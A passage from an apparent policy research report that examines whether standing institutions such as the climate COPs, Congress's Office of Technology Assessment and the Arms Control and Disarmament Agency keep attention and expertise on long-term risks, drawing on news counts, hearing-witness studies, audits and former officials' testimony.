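Regular conferences and reports didn't bring coverage back to its former level. A COP met in each of the next five years, and the IPCC published its fifth assessment in 2013 and 2014. Yet *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), by MeCCO, a media observatory at the University of Colorado, places no year from 2010 to 2018 among the ten with the most global coverage since 2004. The list includes 2007, 2008 and 2009, but not 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement.

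Coverage partly recovered well before the Paris conference opened, but conferences don't seem to have been the main cause. In a January 2014 article listed by MeCCO, the Daily Climate, a news service, attributed 2013's sharp rise in coverage to energy and weather. A year later, the same service reported that coverage had returned to its 2009 peak. The size of the recovery is uncertain, however, because that report is hard to reconcile with MeCCO's ranking, which includes 2009 but not 2014, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* called the 2013 rise a "pseudo boom".

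While coverage was low, the negotiators kept working. In Cancún in 2010 they adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and agreed to set up a Green Climate Fund. In Durban in 2011 they set a 2015 deadline for a new agreement that would apply to all countries. In Warsaw in 2013 they invited every government to prepare a national pledge, and in Lima in 2014 they settled what information the pledges should contain. When heads of government arrived in Paris, they had a draft text and pledges from most countries.

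The Durban decision is the strongest evidence here for the value of a standing process. Governments chose the 2015 deadline when newspaper coverage was relatively low, and a conference already on the calendar gave them the occasion. In terms of the four outcomes of institutionalization, the process survived and the work continued, so an agreement was ready to sign in 2015, but the process had not restored public attention.

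Negotiators had also had two years of preparation and a deadline before Copenhagen, so readiness alone does not explain the Paris Agreement. Several other things had changed by 2015. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, had announced their targets together in November 2014. Solar and wind power had become much cheaper. Governments had stopped trying to negotiate binding emission cuts for one another and let each country set its own, which also allowed President Obama to join without a Senate vote. The French hosts prepared the conference with great care. The design based on national pledges developed partly inside the UN process, but the fall in solar prices and the understanding between the United States and China came mostly from outside it.

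Without the UN process, the US and China could probably still have announced their targets, and some other countries might have followed. It is much less likely that almost two hundred governments would have adopted a common text in the same week. The process seems to have been nearly essential to the form and date of the agreement, but less important to large emitters' willingness to make one.

*Good news about global warming*, a Brookings analysis of over 11 million American news stories from 2011 to 2022, found that every COP after Paris, except a procedural one in Bonn in 2017, got more coverage than any COP before Paris. Paris and Glasgow got the most, which Brookings attributes to hosts who staged them as major events and diplomats who delivered results. It concluded that public attention might be working as a way to enforce climate promises.

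### The downturn since 2021

Coverage has since fallen. The observatory's global count for 2025 was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% lower than in 2021, the highest year on record. MeCCO's *Uncharted territory* (2026) reports that coverage in the first seven months of 2026 was almost 28% below the same months of 2025, although it had been rising again since the spring. In the United States, the share of online news mentioning climate change fell from 3.4% in October 2021, just before the Glasgow conference, to 1.1% in early 2026, according to a count reported in Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever*. Inside Climate News' *The Planet Is Overheating, But You Might Not Know It* reports that the *New York Times* published 646 articles mentioning climate change in October 2021 and 221 in January 2026.

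Part of the fall may be due to a change in vocabulary. *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, from the journalist Chris Mooney's newsletter, notes that a search for "climate change" misses articles that use only other terms, such as "net zero". This can hardly account for a drop of more than half, and it wouldn't explain why the increase in coverage around the conferences has also become smaller.

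That weakening was clearest in the United States. During COP30, in Brazil in November 2025, five leading American newspapers published 362 articles on climate change, fewer than in any other month of that year except May. The American government had sent no delegation, which left reporters without a domestic story, but Mooney, quoted by MeCCO, puts more weight on a general loss of interest. Worldwide, coverage rose slightly in November, then fell 40% in December, according to MeCCO's *The climate crisis intensifies* (2025). MeCCO's *We hope for the best but we prepare for the worst* (2026) reports a rise of less than 1% in January. Torrente (2026) found in *COP31 : jamais la radio et la télévision n’ont aussi peu parlé d’environnement* that French radio and television gave the environment 38% less coverage during COP31 than during COP28 three years earlier. Torrente's organization, QuotaClimat,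 campaigns for more such coverage, but the direction matches the other counts.

These figures are evidence against the idea that a calendar can maintain public attention by itself. Attention declined even though the conferences met every year. The pulses also shrank as general interest fell, and one of them disappeared in American newspapers, so the calendar added the least coverage when interest was lowest.

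The United States, the richest member of these institutions, is leaving them. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the underlying convention is due to follow on 27 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). President Trump has also ordered the US out of the IPCC. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so after that exit the US would have to rejoin the convention first. A member can rejoin the agreement in 30 days.

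The scheduled work has gone on without the United States. Every autumn the UN Environment Programme compares countries' pledges with the Paris goals. Borenstein (2026), in *UN projections say world is losing ground*, reported for the Associated Press that the October 2026 edition projected warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if countries do all they have promised. This was slightly worse than the projection a year earlier, and the report listed the American withdrawal as one of the reasons. The annual report gave a news agency a reason to write about the withdrawal nine months after it had taken effect.

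COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall political agreement. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries, blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to the move away from fossil fuels. Governments did agree on 36 other agenda items, including climate finance and adaptation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Under the convention's draft rules of procedure, unfinished items pass automatically to the next conference, in this case in Ethiopia in November 2027. The rule protects work from a single bad meeting, but it also lets governments postpone difficult questions year after year. In response to the deadlock, *COP31 Shows the Barrel of Tricks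 Is Empty* (2026), published by SEJ, an American society of environmental journalists, questions whether annual gatherings are still the best way forward.

The IPCC's publication dates have proved less fixed than the dates of the COPs. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish the next three volumes, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). One group of countries wants all three published before the formal review of global climate action that ends in late 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the review only if governments settled the timetable by the end of 2026. Governments also failed to agree on a budget, which left the panel in what Carbon Brief calls a "serious funding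 crisis". Scientists are already drafting the volumes, but if these come out after 2028, governments will carry out the review without the assessments meant to inform it.

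## The Office of Technology Assessment: hearings before and after its abolition

News counts can't show what would be lost without a standing body, so more direct evidence has to come from bodies that were abolished. One of the best studied is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The office covered many technologies, from genetic engineering to nuclear defence, so its closure is better evidence of whether legislators lost access to expertise than of whether any single issue lost attention.

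### How the office worked

A technology assessment is an expert study, written for legislators, of a technology's likely effects and the policy options. Congress founded the office because its members felt outmatched by the specialists in the executive branch. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, the 1972 act required the office to give Congress "early indications" of technology's good and bad effects.

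A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. Only the board, the director (in consultation with the board) or a committee chair could start a study, although a chair could act for the committee's senior minority member or for a majority of its members. The staff then assembled a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, hired contractors for specialized questions and sent the draft out for peer review. The final report set out several policy options and their likely consequences, because the office was not allowed to recommend one. A full study usually took 18 months to two years, as Leary (1995) reported in the *New York Times* article *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*.

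Over its life the office produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. At the end it had an annual budget of about $22 million and fewer than 200 employees.

The Office of Technology Assessment took years to earn the trust of both parties. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper critical of missile defence, and the office refused.

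### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in November 1994, for the first time since 1952, on a promise to shrink the government. Congress then gave the office $3.6 million for the 1996 fiscal year, only enough to shut down. Most of the staff stayed to finish what they could before it closed on 30 September 1995, and the director expected to release 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50. The studies they had to abandon included one on protection against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

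The critics had three main complaints. The first was that the office was slow. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said its reports often came out after Congress had decided. The office's director admitted this sometimes happened, but said his staff gave committees interim reports and testimony when asked.

Critics also accused the office of bias. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that it was obsessed with discrediting President Reagan's missile defence programme. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had made a similar charge in a 1984 paper, although the paper also called the office's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. Three outside analysts had reviewed the office's missile defence study and advised the director not to withdraw it, but he had chosen them himself, and Heritage considered them unsympathetic to the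 programme. Defenders pointed out that both sides of a debate often quoted the office's reports.

The most important complaint in the 1995 debate was that the office duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said that the office had "done a good job" but that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the auditor employed accountants, not scientists, and that both agencies were likely to face cuts. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of the office's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that the two bodies worked too differently to merge, and the transfer did not become law.

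None of these complaints explains why so few members fought for the office. The Federation of American Scientists, which supports reviving it, blames low demand, since too few members had ever used it. The office's neutrality rules limited its contact with most of Congress, and in January 1995 the Democratic committee chairs who had been ordering its studies lost their posts. John Gibbons, who had directed the office for 14 years, told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The office was 23 years old, well past the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found US agencies most at risk of being abolished, but its age seems to have mattered less than the new majority's lack of attachment to it.

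### A statute without money

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that established the office. US law separates authorization, which establishes a body, from appropriation, which funds it, and the office lost only its appropriation. It still exists in the legal code and has a duty to warn Congress about harmful technologies, but it has no director, staff or budget.

Agencies with a statute are generally safer, as Lewis found, and a president can't repeal a statute alone. But a statute gives much less protection against Congress, which can close an agency by leaving it out of a yearly spending bill. The office's statute is still in force, so Congress would only need to provide money and appoint a new board to revive it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but the final spending act included nothing. After 31 years, Congress still hasn't revived the office.

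### Witnesses before and after 1995

If other agencies had been doing the same work as the Office of Technology Assessment, committees should hardly have noticed its closure. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, provides the best test of this. They compiled a list of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, sorted them by type of organization, and counted those from universities and think tanks as research witnesses.

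Two House committees had relied heavily on the office: Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space and Technology. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the change in these committees after 1995 with the change in the other House committees over the same years. For example, if the share of research witnesses fell by five percentage points in the two committees and by one point elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of four points. Anything that affected all committees equally, such as a general loss of interest in experts, cancels out.

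The table gives their estimates for the share of research witnesses at legislative hearings. Each figure is the gap between the two groups of committees compared with the gap in 1987–88.

| Congress | Change in the gap, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | 0.1 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| 1991–92 | 0.4 | −3.5 to 4.3 |
| 1993–94 | 0.6 | −1.5 to 2.8 |
| 1995–96 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.2 |
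| 1997–98 | −1.7 | −3.4 to −0.1 |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 | −5.7 to −1.7 |

Research witnesses made up 7.3% of all witnesses before 1995, so Ban and colleagues describe the fall as at least 24%. That figure comes from the smallest of the three later estimates, and the largest would give 63%. But the 7.3% appears to be an average for all committees, and the two that relied on the office probably invited more researchers to begin with, so their proportional loss may have been smaller. Those two committees also heard about two fewer witnesses of all kinds per hearing in 1995–96, but this difference was no longer statistically significant in later years.

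The first three rows are the most important check. They show that the gap did not start to move before 1995, as it would have if the two committees had already been losing interest in researchers. The estimates also take account of the subject of the hearing, whether it concerned a specific bill, whether a subcommittee held it and how many members the committee had. Ban, Park and You (2024) repeat the finding and call the decline stark in *Congressional Capacity and the Search for Specialized Information*, a chapter of their book *Hearings on the Hill*.

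Committees called fewer outside experts after losing their own, though they might have been expected to call more. Ban and colleagues suggest that the office's staff had helped committees find the right scientists and judge between them. If they are right, a standing body can also increase legislators' use of outside experts. The duplication argument did not cover this possible benefit, since it was based only on a comparison of the agencies' reports.

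The closure probably contributed to the decline, but the size of its effect is uncertain. House leaders sharply cut committee staff, who find and prepare witnesses, in the same year. The cuts affected every committee, but may have hurt those with technical subjects more. The Science Committee also had a new chair, Walker, who had little regard for the office's work and may have wanted different witnesses. The timing gives some support to these explanations, because the largest fall came in 1995–96, even though the office was open for the first nine months of 1995 and was publishing faster than usual. The affected group also contains only two committees, and standard confidence intervals are usually too narrow with so few.

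The number of witnesses is also weak evidence of the quality of the laws that followed. Partisan think tanks and university laboratories both count as research, and committees often use hearings to advertise a position they already hold. Ban and colleagues devised a measure of how analytical testimony is, based on 134 word stems such as "data" and "estim", but they left the quality of evidence before and after the closure for future work. They also did not track individual risks. Congress could have held as many hearings as before on climate change or pandemics but heard from fewer scientists. In that case, the issue would have survived while Congress became less prepared to deal with it.

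### The replacement at the Government Accountability Office

In 1995 the House appropriations committee had suggested that other agencies or the National Academy of Sciences could take over any of the office's functions that had to continue. Congress briefly ordered more studies from the National Academies, but soon went back to ordering about as many as before. Congress's auditor, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, did not start its first technology assessment until Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a trial. That assessment, on using biometrics at the border, came out in 2002, and one on cybersecurity followed in 2004. That year the House rejected an amendment to give GAO $30 million for a proper assessment centre. GAO published 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year.

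The work grew quickly only after Congress told GAO to create a more prominent office for it. In January 2019 GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. The team had 116 staff in 2021, according to GAO (2022), and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025. By February 2025 it had published 32 assessments, about five a year, and 53 two-page explainers. The team is now close to the old office in size, but its staff also audit federal science programmes and write guides to good engineering practice.

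In a 2019 study ordered by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended that GAO do more technology assessment and did not recommend reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas 2019) reports that some interviewees for the study doubted whether an "audit culture" suited forward-looking studies. In 2025 GAO said that, by its own assessment, it had substantially closed the gaps the study identified.

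The science team benefits from GAO's established budget, reputation and daily contact with committees, but it is also exposed to disputes over GAO as a whole. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget by 48%, and GAO's head warned that the agency would lose specialized scientific talent, as MeriTalk reported. The dispute had little to do with science. Democrats said that Republicans were punishing GAO for investigating whether the White House had illegally withheld money, while the Republican committee chair complained of "self-directed, liberal initiatives", according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025). Congress did not enact the cut, and GAO's appropriation stayed flat. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) put GAO's total staff at 3,556 in fiscal year 2025 and 3,353 in 2026, with 3,210 requested for 2027. A GAO organization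 chart (GAO, 2026) still lists the science team.

The Office of Technology Assessment still has a statute but no money. GAO has a funded team for technology assessment, but as of 2020 that team had no statute of its own for the work and had done it under instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills.

AI is now a large part of the team's work. Its assessments cover AI in medicine, drug development and natural disaster forecasting, as well as how generative AI is trained and commercially developed and how it affects people and the environment. GAO's *AI Agents* (2025), a short explainer, mentions misuse and unintended consequences. In May 2026 the team began a study of how attackers and defenders use AI, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in the project list of a network of parliamentary technology offices. That month the team also published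 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging how well the United States competes in AI, which includes job losses and energy use among the risks. None of the titles on GAO's April 2026 list is devoted to testing advanced models or losing control of them. The list probably reflects what Congress has asked for, since congressional requests and mandates take up at least 95% of GAO's resources.

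### Succession or gap

AI has also renewed the campaign for a separate office. Tudor (2026) argued for restoring it in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026) notes in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that earlier bills of this kind did not advance and that Congress had about two months left to pass this one.

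The bill addresses the old complaint about slowness by requiring answers within two weeks. That speed would suit AI, where a two-year study might describe models that companies had already replaced. But the staff might be scientists on leave from other jobs for up to a year, which would make it hard for the office to build the memory and long relationships that committees seem to have lost in 1995. The bill also specifies no budget. The latest request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of the old office's final budget, adjusted for inflation.

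Congress terminated the office in 1995, in Peters and Hogwood's sense of the term, because it moved neither the staff nor the money elsewhere. For about seven years no agency of Congress produced technology assessments, and for another seventeen GAO produced very few. Since 2019 a new team has done most of the office's former work, but the original analysts had long since moved on, and the team had to build its own contacts with committees. The sequence is better described as a rebuilding after a gap of more than two decades than as a succession.

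The harm done by the gap is harder to judge. The sponsors of the new bill say in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a statement released by U.S. Representative Don Beyer, that the closure deprived Congress of unbiased expertise just as the digital age began. The hearings study makes it plausible that Congress lost expertise, but nobody has shown that it would have written better laws on the internet or AI if the office had stayed open.

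## The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency: testimony on a merged agency

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) ended more gently than the Office of Technology Assessment, with the US government transferring ACDA's work to the State Department in 1999. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, this was a succession. Arms control still had officials, offices and a budget, but within a large department whose main business was diplomacy. The case can help show whether an issue suffers when its agency becomes part of a larger one, but most of the evidence is testimony from people who had worked for ACDA.

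### An advocate with access to the president

President Kennedy signed the act creating ACDA in September 1961. President Eisenhower had put a single White House adviser, Harold Stassen, in charge of disarmament, and Stassen clashed with the secretary of state. The new agency had its own technical and legal experts. Its director ranked with the deputy secretary of state and could take a disagreement directly to the president.

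Thomas Graham, for many years the agency's general counsel, explained to a Senate subcommittee why a separate agency was needed. In *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, Graham (2008) argues that the State Department exists mainly to maintain good relations with other countries, while arms control often means annoying them. An official who wants to press Pakistan about its nuclear programme will meet resistance from the colleagues who manage relations with Pakistan, and will usually lose. John Holum, ACDA's last director, gives a second reason in his 2013 article *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*. He writes that the armed forces and the Defense Department dislike limits on American weapons, so someone else in policy discussions had to argue that a treaty could make the country safer.

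The agency's best-known success is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament. The State Department had preferred a nuclear force shared with European allies. Graham says that ACDA argued for the treaty almost alone within the executive branch, then led the American side in the negotiations. He adds that the treaty might never have existed without an independent agency. *Looking Back*, a 2005 article by Holum, also says that the State Department opposed the treaty, because the department sided with friendly countries that hoped to keep the option of acquiring nuclear weapons.

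Other governments also wanted such a treaty, and the UN General Assembly had called for one in 1961. So ACDA's contribution was probably to change American policy, which might otherwise have changed later or not at all. James Goodby, a former ACDA staff member, similarly argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that without the agency, Kennedy's government might not have concluded the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

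### The cut of 1973

Graham used to say that, per employee, ACDA was "the most controversial government agency in the history of the world". Its director negotiated the SALT I agreements of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missiles and drew attacks from Senator Henry Jackson. In 1973 the Nixon White House cut the agency's budget by 30%, and a spokesman called what remained "a research and staffing agency". Graham credits a later director, Fred Iklé, with effectively restoring the agency in the mid-1970s, but Graham gives no staff or budget figures for the recovery.

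The cut came a year after a major agreement, so fading attention is unlikely to explain it. The recovery supports Graham's main argument about structure. When a president neglects an independent agency, its offices and senior posts remain, and a later director can use them again. Once a department has absorbed the agency, somebody has to rebuild them first. ACDA kept 70% of its budget in 1973 and recovered within a few years, while the Office of Technology Assessment kept only its statute and has not come back. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an agency is much more likely to recover if it keeps some of its staff than if it keeps only its statute.

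### How the agency ended

ACDA was in decline before the Cold War ended. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) dates the decline to the previous fourteen years, which include the early 1980s, when public fear of nuclear war was intense. By 1992, most arms control ambassadors worked for the State Department, experienced staff had left for jobs elsewhere in the government, and the agency could fund much less research than in the 1960s and 1970s. Expertise had spread through the executive branch, and ACDA was still ahead only in a few areas, such as chemical disarmament and nuclear nonproliferation.

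This finding weakens the case for a separate arms control agency, because other departments now employed people who understood the subject. But Stimson doubted that governments would have been close to signing the Chemical Weapons Convention without ACDA's prodding, expertise and institutional memory. It also warned that the other departments had weak records on nonproliferation and on carrying out treaties.

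The Heritage Foundation wanted to close the agency. Tierney (1995), in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, argued that the United States already had treaties that would take decades to implement, and that too little remained to negotiate to justify a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year. He also thought it wrong for the government to pay an agency to advocate arms control as the preferred way to protect the country, since it was one of several. He pointed out that Ronald Reagan, a sceptic of arms control, had negotiated important treaties after building up American forces. Tierney would have kept most of the agency's functions but divided them among the departments of State, Defense and Energy, with two small independent commissions to watch over verification and nonproliferation.

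In 1993 the State Department tried to take over ACDA. The Defense and Energy departments backed ACDA's independence, and the White House stayed neutral. Support in Congress had weakened, which Graham attributes partly to lower attention to the nuclear threat after the Cold War. After the Republicans won Congress in November 1994, Senator Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to merge ACDA and two other foreign policy agencies into the State Department. Holum blocked the merger in 1995 with the support of the president and vice president.

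By 1996 Helms had leverage because he could hold up the Senate's vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States had to ratify the convention by early 1997 to be an original member and help shape its inspection rules. In December 1996 the White House told Holum that the agency's independence had to end. All four of the agency's assistant director posts were vacant by early 1997, and Holum expected Helms to block any replacements. Experts outside the government showed little interest in saving the agency. Holum and the State Department reached a deal on 18 April 1997, and the Senate approved the convention six days later. An act of 1998 abolished ACDA, which closed on 1 April 1999.

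Lower attention seems to have mattered mainly because it left the agency with few defenders. The other causes of its merger were a hostile committee chairman and an urgent treaty that ACDA itself had helped to negotiate.

### The safeguards and what became of them

Holum's team could still threaten to ask the president for continued independence, so it negotiated unusually good terms. The hardest question was whether a new under secretary of state for arms control could disagree with the secretary in front of the president. Holum made the case for allowing this to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright in a car on the way to a White House meeting. They took opposite sides at the meeting, and on the way back Albright said it had worked well and accepted the plan.

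Graham and Holum describe most of the terms and what became of them. *Securing the Nonproliferation Capability of the Department of State* (Wulf, Rust and Ward, 2008), a report by a volunteer group of mostly former officials, adds to their account. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) traces the later reorganizations.

| Safeguard | What became of it |
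|---|---|
| The under secretary attends National Security Council meetings on arms control, with a vote separate from the secretary's | The law still allowed attendance at the president's direction, but the George W. Bush administration did not use it |
| The under secretary can write to the president through the secretary, who must forward the memo | The practice had withered away by 2013 |
| The under secretary oversees all the department's arms control work, with a temporary exception for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe | Special envoys from outside the office often led important negotiations |
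| The department chairs the government's working group on nonproliferation and can call meetings of the one on arms control | Graham was asking Congress to restore this leadership role by 2008 |
| Arms control and nonproliferation have separate bureaus | The department merged them in 2005, moved some offices out again in 2010 and merged the bureaus in 2025 |
| Verification staff, who judge whether other countries comply, stay independent | They got their own bureau in 2000, but the department later combined it with arms control negotiation |
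| ACDA's general counsel becomes an associate legal adviser for arms control | Holum thought in 2013 that the old legal office, with its records of past negotiations, was probably irretrievable |
| Technical experts keep their job security and career prospects | Many left, and career diplomats took several of the senior posts |

Most of these protections depended on officials wanting to use them. The new structure operated for only 20 months before President Clinton left office. The next under secretary, John Bolton, had strong doubts about the value of treaties and, by Holum's account, worked almost entirely with staff who shared his views. A 1998 presidential directive guaranteed the seat at the National Security Council, but it couldn't oblige a later president to listen. Graham says that changing the reorganization plan required new legislation, yet in 2005 the State Department notified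 Congress that it would merge the two bureaus and went ahead.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Graham, Holum and Goodby had all worked for ACDA, as had Norman Wulf, who led the volunteer group. They knew from experience how decisions were made, but they also had reasons to think well of their old agency. Tierney, on the other side, had spent twelve years there as a special assistant. Ratz, a younger scholar at Harvard, drew on case studies and interviews in *Organizing for Arms Control* (2013). He concluded that the merger had weakened the government's analysis and decision-making, and he recommended a new independent agency. Interviews can show what experienced people believe the government lost, but they are less useful for judging whether it would have acted differently with ACDA still in place.

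The former officials' own examples show the difficulty. Graham lists the setbacks of the Bush years, including the American withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences and the decision not to seek ratification of a nuclear test ban. But the president opposed these agreements, and presidents also chose ACDA's directors, so a separate agency seems unlikely to have saved the treaties. Holum gives the more modest example of a nuclear cooperation deal with India, which has nuclear weapons and has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2005–07 the State Department's nonproliferation experts objected to the deal and lost the argument inside the department. Holum admits that the deal would almost certainly have gone through even if they had been able to press their case at a higher level, but he thinks the United States might have got better terms, such as an Indian commitment to eliminate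 its nuclear weapons eventually.

GAO's *State Department* (2009), an audit of the 2005–06 merger, is more independent and more specific. The total number of positions in the affected bureaus hardly changed, from 440 in 2004 to 434 in 2008, but two areas of work lost most of their staff. A senior official told the auditors that the department had reduced its work on strategic arms talks with Russia from three offices with 22 people to one office with four, which he presented as a gain in efficiency. The office responsible for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, lost nine of its 14 staff.

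Specialists also had poor career prospects. Before the merger, about 12% of the diplomats in the nonproliferation bureau won promotion each year, compared with 40% in the regional bureaus. In the merged bureau, only two diplomats won promotion from 2006 to 2008. Ten years after ACDA closed, the State Department had still not added the duties of the bureaus that replaced it to the manual that defines what each bureau does.

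The audit also contains evidence in favour of reorganizing. In 2004 the department's inspector general found that the nonproliferation staff were overworked, while some people in the arms control bureau were embarrassed by how little they had to do. An administration with little interest in new treaties would produce this imbalance, but the imbalance still gave managers a reasonable argument for moving people. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, wanted more work on terrorism and smuggling networks, and the department created new offices for both. GAO found that the department had set no measurable goals for the merger, so the department could not show whether the merger had met most of its aims.

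Events after 2009 count against the former officials' more pessimistic claims. Wulf and colleagues had called the State Department's structure "entirely inadequate" for the broader agenda they expected the next president to pursue. But in April 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads. American officials negotiated it in about a year, without ACDA and before the Obama administration reorganized the bureaus. Holum himself considers the treaty a major achievement and praises Obama's appointees.

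A president who wanted a treaty could therefore get one from the State Department. The negotiators could build on the definitions and inspection rules in the 1991 START treaty, so their success doesn't show that the department could have designed such an agreement from scratch. The merger probably reduced the supply of specialists and the chance that a dissenting view would reach the president. Both matter most when the president isn't already interested, which is also when the damage is hardest to see from outside.

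### The merger of 2025

In July 2025 the State Department again merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, forming the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. The under secretary responsible for the new bureau kept the political-military affairs bureau and took charge of three others, which cover counterterrorism, narcotics and law enforcement, and emerging threats, including malicious uses of AI.

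Thomas DiNanno, who holds the post, defended the change before the Senate in March 2026. In his prepared statement, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026), he said that the two old bureaus had often been at odds and now worked together. As evidence he listed agreements on civil nuclear power, more than a hundred diplomatic requests to stop missile-related shipments, and a doubling of visa denials to protect sensitive technology. These results mostly concern nonproliferation and trade, and none of them limits a nuclear arsenal, although DiNanno said that the new bureau was also pursuing talks with other nuclear powers. The group has an annual budget of $9.1 billion, but almost all of this is foreign assistance, so the figure is weak evidence of how many arms control experts the department still employs.

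Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a nonprofit that campaigns for such agreements, and had criticized the plan in June 2025. He reported that current and former officials expected it to reduce the government's capacity, because one assistant secretary would replace two and the under secretary would have many more subjects to follow. They also feared that staff cuts and retirements would remove expertise that senior officials depend on.

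Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former deputy assistant secretaries of state, took a more favourable view in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They argued that merging the bureaus would not harm arms control, since the real obstacles were Russia's and China's lack of interest in serious negotiations. They also considered the old division confusing, because both bureaus had offices working on biological weapons. They thought an under secretary who controlled more money and programmes might finally win arguments against the regional bureaus, which had pushed the under secretary's office aside since ACDA closed.

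In 1961, Kennedy's advisers wanted a small agency that could oppose the State Department from outside, while Schwartz and Wier want an office large enough to prevail inside it. A bigger portfolio may bring more influence, but the under secretary could easily devote that influence to drug cartels. They also worry about staff cuts, and write that funding and support for the specialists would matter much more than the number of bureaus. Kimball agrees, and GAO's figures from the previous merger suggest that they are right.

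### US–Russian arms control after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving no treaty that limits American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The two governments had used its one permitted extension in 2021. Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement, but Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). DiNanno told the Senate that the treaty no longer served American interests because it did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or any of China's. The administration wants a new agreement that includes China.

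These decisions give no good reason to blame the reorganization. New START's expiry date was set long before the 2025 merger. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty a year later, both while the older bureaus still existed. In 2026 Trump turned down Putin's offer. An independent agency might have argued for accepting it, but nothing suggests that he refused because nobody had told him of the alternative.

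The number of specialists would matter more if negotiations began. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday", because they would require long, meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Their statement also contained no steps toward limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

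The three countries already had a standing forum for this subject, the P5 process, in which they have held formal talks on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010. Kimball points out that the process has produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament in that time.

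## Histories of the arms-control expert community

Some nuclear arms-control experts work outside government, in universities, think tanks and nonprofits, often funded by private foundations, so a president who loses interest in the subject can't dismiss them. Several histories credit these experts with developing proposals that governments ignored at the time, and with supplying ideas and people when governments became interested again.

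### The network and its donors

Atomic scientists founded the oldest parts of the network. Veterans of the wartime bomb project set up the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 to influence nuclear policy. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together for private talks. The Arms Control Association followed in 1971, and research centres at universities such as Harvard, Princeton and Stanford trained specialists.

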